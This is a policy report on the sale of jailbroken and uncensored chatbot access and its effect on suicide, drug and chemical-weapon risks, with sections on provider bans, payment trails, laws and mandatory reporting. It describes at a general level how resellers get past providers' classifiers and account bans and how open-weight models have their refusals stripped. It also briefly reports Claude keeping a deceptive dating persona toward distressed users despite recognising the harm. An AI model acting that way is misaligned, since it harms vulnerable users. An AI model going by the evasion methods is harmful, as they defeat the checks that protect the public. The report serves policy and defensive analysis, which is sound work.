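Trained refusals are part of the model, so they survive any sale that delivers the model unaltered, but many sales don't deliver it unaltered. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited three unofficial resellers that academic researchers often use. They tested eight advertised models at each reseller with questions whose answers help identify a model. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers pointed to a different model from the one advertised. The same test was right 96% of the time on services whose models the researchers knew.

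Resold models also responded differently to jailbreaks than official ones. In one test, a reseller's version of GPT-5-mini scored 0.05 for harmfulness, against 0.01 for the official version. In another, resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 0.67, against 0.90 for the official version. The cause is unclear, because the identity test had matched all these resold versions to the advertised models. Buyers can't rely on a resold model having either the usual safeguards or weaker ones.

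The provider's classifiers also check requests that arrive through a reseller. OpenAI tells API customers that it sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. A customer who repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email. If they continue, they lose access to the model, usually after seven days.

A wrapper's jailbreak has to get past these classifiers as well as the model's training. This has become harder, but people still manage it. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), more than 1,700 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak against Anthropic's newest defences by January 2026, although testers found narrower ones. Klempner reports that a researcher got Fable 5 to answer questions about explosives and dangerous chemistry within two days of its release. A different jailbreak, which concerned software, apparently led to the government's order.

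Resale weakens account monitoring even when the model still refuses. OpenAI can block one user of an outside product if the business running it supplies user identifiers, but these are "recommended but not required" and only as reliable as the business that supplies them. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, warns its customers that requests without an identifier all appear to the provider under a single identity.

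The login software company Okta found a reseller of Claude access with 881 users. If one of them asked about a nerve agent, Anthropic could refuse the request but might know only which of the reseller's accounts it came through. Banning that account would cut off the wrong people, or nobody if the reseller had spare accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one resale network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed unrelated customers' requests together.

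Buying resold access doesn't hide every user. Anthropic traced some accounts to specific researchers at a rival AI company, partly from technical data attached to their requests. But that company had exchanged more than 150,000 messages with Claude in recognizable patterns. Someone who asked 40 questions about chemistry would leave much less evidence.

The crisis response consists of a banner and the model's own reply. Anthropic runs the automated detection for the banner in its consumer app, so someone who buys resold API access probably won't see it. They are more likely to still get the model's supportive reply. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 without the website's system prompt, the model responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk and in 86% of longer conversations. Those results are from late 2025, and a jailbreak meant to stop refusals might also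 weaken the supportive reply.

Age checks are also mostly found in the consumer apps. OpenAI's age estimates apply to ChatGPT's consumer plans, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). If an adult and a teenager share a resold account, the estimate is based on a mixture of both people's use. For products built on the API, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that users log in and adds that asking for a credit card or ID reduces risk further. A reseller that takes cryptocurrency and asks for no personal details checks neither. Parental alerts fail because a resold account is unlikely to be linked to a parent's.

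### Four people who might pay

The entries in this table are all inferred, since no study has followed such buyers.

| Who is asking | Is payment a barrier? | What does it add to free sources? | Which chance to intervene is lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult in a suicidal crisis | Only for someone who doesn't already subscribe | Very little information | Helpline banner and trusted-contact alert |
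| A teenager | Often | Little that a false birthday doesn't | Teen safeguards and parental alert |
| Someone seeking to make drugs | Hardly | Mainly convenience | Account ban and the provider's records |
| Someone seeking a chemical weapon | Hardly | A stronger model, if the jailbreak works | Review of the requests and a way to identify the person |

For an adult in crisis, having to find and pay a seller causes some delay, and research on suicide prevention suggests that even a short delay can matter. But there is no delay for someone who subscribed months earlier. Most of the uncensored websites that researchers have identified sell sexual role-play, so the person most likely to discuss suicide with a paid uncensored chatbot is probably an existing customer who came for something else. That customer never set out to avoid the safeguards and may not know they are missing. (Anyone in crisis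 can call or text 988 in the US and Canada, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland.)

For a suicidal user, the main loss with jailbroken access is contact with people who could help. On its own services, Anthropic may offer a helpline or a short safety plan for getting through difficult moments, and ChatGPT may alert a trusted contact. Someone selling jailbroken access has no obvious reason to build these features. An uncensored role-play character may also be trained to agree with the user, even one in despair.

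This case also shows a limit of safeguards that work by wearing people down. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe how a company might argue that its safeguards make misuse too slow for most beginners. They warn that this argument is hard to make where a few requests can cause serious harm. In a suicidal crisis, one bad answer may be enough to cause such harm.

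Teenagers are less likely to have a bank card, and a payment on a parent's card may show up on the statement. But at least one wrapper has a free tier, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* describes resale at a tenth of the official price. Jailbreak-for-pay mainly gives teenagers a way out of the stricter version of ChatGPT, and outside testers found that a false birthday can do the same for free.

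The teenager's parents may be worse off than if they had never linked accounts. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, parents cannot read or monitor the chats through the parental controls. If the worrying conversations move to a resold account, the parents receive no alerts and may take this as good news.

For someone who wants to make drugs for sale, a subscription of $20 or $50 is small compared with the cost of equipment. They also have less need for one, because the providers' strongest classifiers do not appear to target drugs, and free uncensored models answer most questions about illegal activity. If they do subscribe, the chatbot provider loses the chance to ban their account and has no record linking the questions to them. How much this matters depends on whether the provider would have acted. OpenAI banned the users who had asked about poisons but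 reported none of them to the authorities.

The buyer may also get bad advice. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, the resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 37% of medical exam questions right, against 84% for the official model. A beginner would have trouble noticing such a drop. Poor answers make it harder to produce a drug, but they don't necessarily reduce the harm, because they can also injure the maker or leave customers with a contaminated product.

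Payment is even less of a barrier to a chemical attack. Clymer and colleagues assume a beginner acting alone may have up to $30,000. But a wrapper is least likely to work for this buyer, because chemical weapons are among the subjects the provider's classifiers target most closely. A service running an uncensored model avoids the classifiers but is limited to what that model can produce, and Klempner says open-weight models lag furthest behind on the hardest technical tasks.

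A patient attacker may not need a seller. In February 2026, staff at Alice, the safety company where Klempner works, posed as lone attackers and, by conversation alone, got several leading models to give usable answers about biological weapons and explosives, which the company's own scientists checked. The test focused on those two areas but also covered chemical threats, and one model explained how to extract a toxin listed under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Alice has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells this kind of testing, but GAO had similar success with ordinary accounts.

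The most serious loss in this case is the provider's ability to identify the person making the requests. If someone building a weapon goes through a reseller, the provider may notice the repeated requests but have no name to give the police. The seller might be a witness instead, but probably an unwilling one.

### Would less effort mean more attackers?

Paid access could also increase the risk by saving people effort, even if it taught them nothing they couldn't learn elsewhere. Klempner claims that roughly half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort needed to advance a plot doubles. Judging by its wording, this claim probably comes from Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a report for the research organization GovAI.

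Righetti's version is much narrower. It measures time rather than effort in general, and it covers only individuals trying to make a biological weapon that could start an epidemic who are willing to spend at least a month on it. The share of them who would spend at least *t* months is *t*<sup>−*k*</sup>, with a best guess of *k* = 1. At that value, half would spend at least two months, a quarter at least four, and an eighth at least eight.

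This curve is a rough fit to thin evidence. Righetti used a survey of experts and forecasters, studies of how terrorists prepare, and a review of past plots, then checked the result against studies of diets and New Year's resolutions. The review included 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Six of them lasted at least three months, five at least six months, three at least a year and one at least two years. Only one of six ended in the doubling from three months to six, while two of three ended in the doubling from one year to two. Many plots in the review ended because police arrested the plotters, so their length is weak evidence of when the plotters would have given up. Righetti admits that "we are fairly ignorant here".

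Suppose the claim holds and 1,000 people would each spend at least a month on a plot that takes eight months. With *k* = 1, 125 of them would persist to the end. If a purchase cut the work to two months, 500 would persist, which is four times as many. Across Righetti's 90% range for *k*, 0.5 to 1.55, the increase would be between twofold and about 8.6-fold.

In practice, buying jailbreak access would probably save much less than three quarters of the work. A chatbot can shorten the research and planning, but the person still has to obtain materials and do the practical work. The next table assumes that planning takes two of the eight months.

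| Invented case | Months needed | People who persist, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 8 | 125 |
| Paid access cuts all the work to a quarter | 2 | 500 |
| Paid access removes only the planning | 6 | 167 |
| A free uncensored model removes the planning but takes a week to set up | About 6.25 | 160 |

Even if the chatbot did all the planning instantly, the number who persist would rise by a third rather than fourfold. Most of that increase would come from the free model. Paying for access adds seven people, or about 4%.

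Klempner disagrees about the free model, arguing that switching to an open-weight model and learning to remove its safeguards is enough to double the effort of an attack. If he is right, a seller who offers such a model ready to use could double the number of people who persist. But free software can now remove a model's refusals in minutes, and thousands of altered models are available to download, so setting one up seems unlikely to add months to a plot. It could double the effort of a week-long project, but Righetti's curve doesn't cover projects that short.

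Someone who would otherwise struggle with a mainstream chatbot's safeguards could save more time. In the model by Clymer and colleagues, a person's time with the chatbot is *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*), where *r* is the number of answers they need, *Q* is the number of requests they make per day, and *E*(*r*) is the time they spend evading safeguards, which grows with *r*. A reliable jailbreak would replace *E*(*r*) with the one-off effort of finding a seller.

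In an invented example, a person needs 100 answers and can ask for five a day, which takes 20 days. Getting past the safeguards takes another half a day per answer, or 50 days in all. Buying a working jailbreak in two days would cut the total from 70 days to 22. The saving disappears if the jailbreak stops working, or if the person would have downloaded a free model anyway.

The number of people who persist is also a poor guide to the number who succeed. People who would give up early are probably less skilled or less determined, so a shortcut that keeps them going may produce few extra attacks. In Righetti's survey of experts, people willing to spend at least six months account for about 85% of the expected laboratory successes among science graduates. But a faster plot gives the police less time to discover it.

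The claim makes even less sense for the other harms. A suicidal crisis can pass in minutes, so a curve that starts at one month doesn't cover it. People who make drugs may be more persistent than Righetti's attackers because they expect to earn money, and they can often learn from others in the trade.

### Do sellers spread dangerous skills?

The main reason to worry is that non-experts greatly outnumber experts. Righetti estimates that about 20 million people worldwide have a science degree and enough money to equip a small biology laboratory, compared with about 150,000 who have a relevant doctorate. In his model, AI enables another 10% of the science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps with planning. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to about 1%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%.

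A service that removed every safeguard from a sufficiently capable model could create those conditions, but no known service does. The estimate also depends on a virus spreading from person to person, which a chemical weapon cannot do. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened yet and that the most serious warnings rest on limited evidence.

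Resale can spread a model's abilities even if no customer asks anything dangerous. Okta points out that a reseller can see every prompt and has a reason to keep the exchanges, since AI developers may want them for training. Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. Anthropic expects such models to lack Claude's safeguards. But it competes with these companies and says they mainly sought skills such as coding and reasoning, so its account is weak evidence about chemistry.

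Many sellers deliver a weaker model than they advertise or nothing at all, and others soon disappear. Four of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by publication. The opposing view is that these problems limit the damage, but fraud protects the public only if it makes buyers give up, and someone who loses $50 to a fraud can still download a free model.

Payment trails also offer some protection, mostly after the fact. Investigators can trace many cryptocurrency payments once they have a suspect or a seized server, and the seller may have kept the buyer's questions. This might deter a cautious buyer, but a resold account is still harder to trace than a subscription in the buyer's own name.

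For drugs and chemical weapons, the second view currently has better evidence. Sellers have to compete with free models, and the providers' classifiers still make it harder to get the most dangerous answers from the best closed models. That could change if sellers found a jailbreak that reliably defeated those classifiers. For suicide, the buyer's skill hardly matters. The added risk comes from losing the helpline, the alert and a chatbot trained to respond with care, and this can happen as easily with a cheap, outdated model as with an advanced one.

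Test purchases would help settle the disagreement about skills. Researchers could buy access from each kind of seller, then put the same questions to the paid service, a free uncensored model and the official chatbot, using harmless procedures in place of dangerous chemistry. If the paid services gave clearly better help than the free models, sellers would be spreading capability. Researchers could also test the effort claim by giving beginners one of the three and recording how long they took and when they gave up.

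Records from real cases could show how often people pay for jailbroken chatbots. Police who seize a seller's server could count the customers who asked about suicide, drugs or weapons. Investigators who examine the devices of people who died by suicide or ran a drug laboratory could note whether they had used an official chatbot, a paid service or a free model. If investigators examined devices from just 60 representative drug laboratories and found no paid access, the true share of laboratories using it would probably be below 5%. Chemical attacks are too rare to count this way, so evidence on them would have to come from test purchases and trials.

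## What can be done about the sale of unsafeguarded access?

A seller of unsafeguarded access needs a model, a way to find customers and a way to take payment. AI companies, websites, payment services and courts can each interfere with one of these. AI companies have made most of the documented attempts to do so, and the sellers they ban often return with new accounts.

### Bans by AI companies

The most detailed recent account of resale is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. Resellers open thousands of accounts under false identities and pass their customers' requests through them. In one case, Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to identify the organization behind a group of accounts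 so that it can act against all of them together. It also asks suspected resellers to verify their identity, and bans those who don't.

Most of these cases involved companies that were copying Claude's abilities or using it from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. One finding more relevant to chemical weapons came from a review of 30 days of activity, in which Anthropic found about 35 research efforts linked to state institutions it considers adversarial. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses. Anthropic separately described research on new compounds that could become either medicines or toxic agents. It says such institutions routinely get around its access controls, partly through relays that pass on their requests. These users are trained, state-backed scientists, so the finding is weak evidence of what a lone buyer could do.

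In another case, a Chinese app studio used resold access to run more than 4,700 invented dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. Some of those people disclosed serious illness or acute distress. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude's internal reasoning identified the harm, but its replies stayed in character. This was probably due more to the studio's instructions than to the resale, since a customer with an ordinary API account could have written the same instructions. Resale did make it easier for the studio to replace accounts that Anthropic banned.

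Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is almost eight times the 1.45 million it reported in January for the previous six months. The totals cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how many of the accounts belonged to resellers. A rising total could also mean that banned sellers are opening more accounts, which would make the total a poor measure of success.

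Bans also affect innocent customers. About 398,000 users appealed in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11%. The number of mistaken bans is probably higher because some people don't appeal. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reported that a legitimate company lost more than 60 accounts at once in April 2026, apparently because of an automated error. Anthropic later restored them.

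A seller can also move to a provider with weaker safeguards. Anthropic says that the Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills after the model's safeguards got in the way, and that its employees then switched to an older Claude model and a rival American one because they thought those had weaker safeguards. A ban on sellers by one company therefore protects the public much less if its competitors don't follow.

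Open-weight models limit what any provider can do. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* compares two products the security company Cato Networks found on a criminal forum in 2025. One sent requests to Grok, so xAI could in theory recognize the seller's instructions and cut off access. The other used an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, which can do neither.

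### Routing companies, model hosts and forums

Some requests reach the provider through a routing company, which offers many models through one account. Unlike the provider, the routing company can see which customer sent each request, so it could ban one buyer without cutting off everyone else. Cloud platforms also sell access to Claude. Anthropic found resellers spreading their traffic across these platforms and its own API, so a ban in one place may leave the rest of the network working.

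Hugging Face and similar websites could remove altered models, as Hugging Face has occasionally done. In 2022, after AI researchers objected, it disabled downloads of a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an online message board known for extremist content. People had already copied the model, so it remained available elsewhere. Removal would probably work better against casual users than against sellers, who need to download a model only once.

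Hosts generally have no legal duty to remove a model just because it rarely refuses requests. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to let people report illegal content and to deal with those reports, but an uncensored model is not illegal content in itself. A host would have a clearer reason to act if the model's maker advertised it for poisoning people.

Police can close the forums where sellers advertise, but the effect may be temporary. Law enforcement agencies have repeatedly taken down the forum where Cato Networks found the two products, and criminals have revived it. Publicity can also close a particular service. The well-known tool shut down after a journalist identified its creator, although other sellers still use its name.

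### Payments, app stores and search engines

Payment companies could refuse to serve the sellers. In May 2025, Civitai, a website for sharing image-generating models, lost its card payments because its processor objected to the site's adult content. Civitai stayed online and accepted other forms of payment, including cryptocurrency. A criminal seller who already takes cryptocurrency would lose even less. The measure would have more effect on websites that sell uncensored chat openly by subscription, because many of their customers probably expect to pay by card.

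Banks must report transactions that they suspect of financing terrorism or laundering money, but a $20 chatbot subscription gives them little reason for suspicion. Card companies may be more useful for identifying the accounts that resellers open with AI companies. Resellers often pay for these accounts with stolen cards, and a bank that spots the fraud can tell the AI company which accounts to examine.

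App stores can remove a product from millions of phones at once. Anthropic gave Apple and Google information about the dating apps, which the studio had designed to pass the stores' reviews. Anthropic's report doesn't describe what the two companies did with the information. Removal would not affect services that customers reach through a website or messaging app, which is how many buyers get jailbroken access.

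Search engines can make these websites harder to find, but no published study seems to have tested whether this reduces sales. This step would probably help most with people who come across a service by accident, including people in crisis. People who already trade on criminal forums can find a seller without a search engine.

### Microsoft's lawsuit

The best-documented legal action against sellers began in December 2024, when Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how the group used exposed customer credentials to get into accounts on AI services, including Microsoft's own. They altered what the services would do, then resold access with instructions for producing forbidden content. Some members built the tools, some supplied them to customers, often at several prices,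 and others used them.

A court order let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. The court unsealed the case in January 2025, according to Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. Members of the group then speculated about who would be identified. Some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and others published the lawyers' personal details. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, who lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

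The lawsuit disrupted this group, but it is harder to say whether it reduced the trade, because Microsoft gave no figures on how many customers found another seller. The company said that no disruption is complete in one day. The harmful content in the case was sexual imagery, including fake images of celebrities, so the lawsuit offers no direct evidence about suicide, drugs or chemical weapons.

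Microsoft's case also worked partly because the group had broken into other people's accounts. The case would have been much weaker against a seller who runs an open-weight model on a rented computer, since that seller hasn't broken into anyone's account. Punishing all four named defendants would require courts in several countries to cooperate.

### The law in December 2026

Most of the relevant laws apply to large AI developers or to companies that run chatbots. Few were written with jailbreak sellers in mind.

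| Law | Does it reach a third-party seller? | Does it reach an uncensored model? | Does it reach a foreign service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, on companion chatbots | Yes, if the product is a companion chatbot | The service that uses it, but probably not the files | Yes, if people in California can use it |
| California's SB 53, on frontier models | Not normally | Mainly through the original developer | Probably, if a large developer does business there |
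| EU AI Act | Lightly, unless the seller is also a model developer | Mainly through the original developer | Yes, if it is on the EU market |
| UK crimes of encouraging suicide or serious self-harm | Only if the seller intends to encourage or assist | Only through a person with that intent | Sometimes, but prosecution is difficult |
| UK Online Safety Act | Yes, if the service has certain features | The service that uses it, on the same condition | Yes, if it has sufficient links to the UK |

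The California Legislature's *SB 243*, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report annually on these protocols to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. A person injured by a violation can sue for damages.

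The law defines an operator as anyone who makes such a platform available to a user in California, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. It can therefore cover a foreign role-play website that runs an uncensored model. Enforcing the law against these websites could do more to prevent suicide than any action against criminal forums, because most of the uncensored services that researchers have identified sell sexual role-play. A website that offers such role-play without a crisis protocol is probably already breaking the law.

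It is less clear that SB 243 covers a chatbot sold for hacking. The law applies to companion chatbots, which must be able to meet a user's social needs, and it excludes some products, such as customer service bots. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that some decisions about who must comply may be subjective. The law probably doesn't cover someone who uploads a model's files but doesn't run a chatbot.

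California has since gone further for children with SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. The law requires chatbot operators to have safety plans, limit the time that minors spend with companion chatbots, and alert parents if the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies could be liable if they fail to act. OpenAI supported the bill. California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the following year at the earliest, so operators probably don't have to comply yet. Even after the law takes effect, a seller who doesn't know a buyer's age or parents won't be able to alert the parents.

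SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, concerns much larger disasters (Office of the Governor of California (2025)). It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must report critical safety incidents to the state and publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with chemical weapons that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The law lets developers choose their own safeguards, and a seller who only rents a model has none of these duties.

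The EU AI Act puts similar duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply. Developers who sign it agree to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and to make their safeguards hold up against jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model. The four risks specifically named in the code do not include ordinary drug production or individual suicides. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers.

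EU rules do little to restrain people who alter models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses at least a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing refusals can take minutes on an ordinary computer, far below that threshold. The AI Act also bans AI that manipulates people or exploits their age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. That ban could cover some abusive companion services, but not a model that simply answers dangerous questions.

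In England and Wales, someone who intentionally encourages or assists another person's suicide can go to prison for up to 14 years. The Online Safety Act 2023 created a separate crime of encouraging or assisting serious self-harm, with a maximum of five years. Prosecutors must prove intent, though they don't have to show that the accused knew who the victim would be. The law doesn't treat a chatbot as having intent. A seller who markets a chatbot to push people toward suicide could be guilty, but a seller whose role-play character agrees with a suicidal customer would probably say that they never meant it to.

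The Online Safety Act also places duties on online services, whether or not they have criminal intent. As passed, the Act covers services where users share content with one another and services that search the web, so it applies to some chatbots but not to one that does neither. In February 2026, the British government announced that it would bring all chatbot providers under the duties on illegal content. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine foreign companies, though collecting the money may be difficult. It can also ask a court to order payment companies, search engines, app stores or internet providers to stop serving a website, which comes closer than any other power in these laws to disrupting a sale at several points at once.

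Ofcom's experience with a foreign suicide forum shows the likely limits of regulating services based abroad. Ofcom opened an investigation in April 2025. The forum blocked British visitors a few months later, but Ofcom then received evidence that the block was incomplete.

### Must a provider report dangerous users?

In the United States, chatbot providers have no general duty to report a user who may be planning violence, making drugs or considering suicide. The clearest exception is child sexual abuse material, which federal law requires them to report. Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026. SB 53 also requires developers to tell an authority within 24 hours of discovering a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but few worrying conversations would qualify.

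The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring a hosting service to tell the authorities when it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Anthropic accepts that some features of the Claude website fall under the Act, but it is less clear how far the reporting duty covers private conversations with a chatbot.

The debate became urgent after a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. OpenAI had noticed the shooter's account beforehand but did not tell the police because it had decided that the activity did not meet its standard at the time, an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (Geist (2026)). Two weeks after the shooting, the company said it had changed its policy and would now have referred the messages to police (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes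 would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026)). The government of British Columbia and some of the victims' families have sued OpenAI.

Supporters of a legal duty argue that a company should not set its own standard when it can ignore that standard without penalty. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, compares AI companies with banks and health professionals, who must report some dangers. On December 3, 2026, 21 American prosecutors urged AI companies to have people review high-risk conversations about guns and refer serious threats to police or mental health crisis teams. They pointed out that OpenAI still has no mandatory policy for alerting the police about users who indicate a plan to harm others (ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026)).

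The main practical objection to mandatory reporting is that a company sees only the conversation. In Tumbler Ridge, the police already knew about the shooter's mental health crises and the guns in the home, while OpenAI did not (CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*). A report from OpenAI might have given the police the information they lacked, but they had other warnings and the attack still happened. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, expects companies facing penalties to report every ambiguous case and leave the police to sort through the reports.

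Two reports that Anthropic made voluntarily had different outcomes. In August 2026, it told San Francisco police about a user who appeared to threaten its chief executive and claimed to own a rifle. The man said he had been joking, and the police neither charged nor detained him, according to Grenada Chronicle's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera article. In Florida, a woman faces a felony charge after Anthropic reported violent ideas she had shared with Claude (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). These outcomes don't establish whether the woman would have acted or whether the San Francisco report was reasonable.

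Expert screening could reduce unnecessary police visits, which may frighten people and sometimes lead to violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) recommends screening as part of a reporting law, while accepting that it cannot remove the risk. How well screening works would depend heavily on the number of cases. Experts could not assess every ChatGPT user who shows signs of suicidal intent, since there are more than a million a week, but a small specialist team could review the hundreds of cases in the Wall Street Journal's report on poisons and biological weapons.

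The case for mandatory reporting is strongest for credible attempts to make a chemical weapon, which are rare and could cause enormous harm. It is weakest for suicide, because a person in crisis has usually committed no crime and may stay silent for fear of a police visit. Drug production falls in between, because a plan to supply a dangerous drug may endanger many people, but a single question about synthesis is poor evidence of such a plan.

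Canada is considering a more limited rule. Bill C-34 would require regulated chatbot services to describe how they refer serious risks to the police and publish how often they do so (McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026)). Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* explains that the bill would not require them to make a report in any particular case. The bill was still before Parliament in October 2026, when the government published a statement on the rights it affects (Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026)). Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, also prefers transparency to a duty to report what people write in private. Published figures would at least show whether companies report ten people a year or ten thousand, which the public needs to know before deciding whether to require more.

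None of these rules would work well against jailbreak-for-pay. The AI company often cannot identify a reseller's customers, and a criminal seller is unlikely to report them. Strict reporting rules could even drive some worried but harmless users to these services, which seem more private.

### What stricter rules would cost

Researchers would bear much of the burden of stricter filters and reporting. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models cannot reliably distinguish a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm. A mistaken police report could harm a novelist or a biology student much more than a refusal, which might waste an afternoon.

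Anthropic has concluded that filters alone cannot separate good from bad uses of its models' most advanced biology skills, and that it should offer those skills only to users it has checked. This would shut out some independent researchers. It would also suit Anthropic commercially, because customers would need its approval.

Scanning conversations affects the privacy of more users than identity checks do. A provider can limit identity checks to people who want restricted help, but it can find dangerous conversations only by scanning those of harmless users too. Jenin Younes, an American civil liberties lawyer, said that forcing companies to build such surveillance is "probably a bridge too far for me", though she found the risk of mass casualties hard to dismiss. OpenAI and Anthropic already scan many conversations, so for them a reporting law would mainly change who learns the results,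 but a smaller company might have to start scanning.

Rules against open-weight models would have the widest effects. A ban on hosting models that rarely refuse would also cover many that nobody altered for a harmful purpose, including unfinished models that developers build on. Safety researchers need altered models too, for example to measure how much help a chatbot could give without its safeguards. Running a model on one's own computer is also the most secure way to ask a chatbot a medical or legal question in private.

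Lawmakers could instead require the original developers to release only models whose safeguards nobody can remove. Developers don't yet know how to build such safeguards reliably, so a strict version of the rule would stop the release of capable open-weight models altogether. That might be justified for a model that could help a beginner make a nerve agent, but it would be hard to justify just to prevent answers about common drugs. The rule also wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

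Some measures against sellers would burden the public much less. AI companies could share information about resale networks, customers could protect their API keys better, and routing companies could give each user an identifier that doesn't reveal their name. California could also enforce the crisis protocol that SB 243 already requires of companion websites. These measures would not stop someone from running an uncensored model at home, but they would leave open-weight models available to everyone else.
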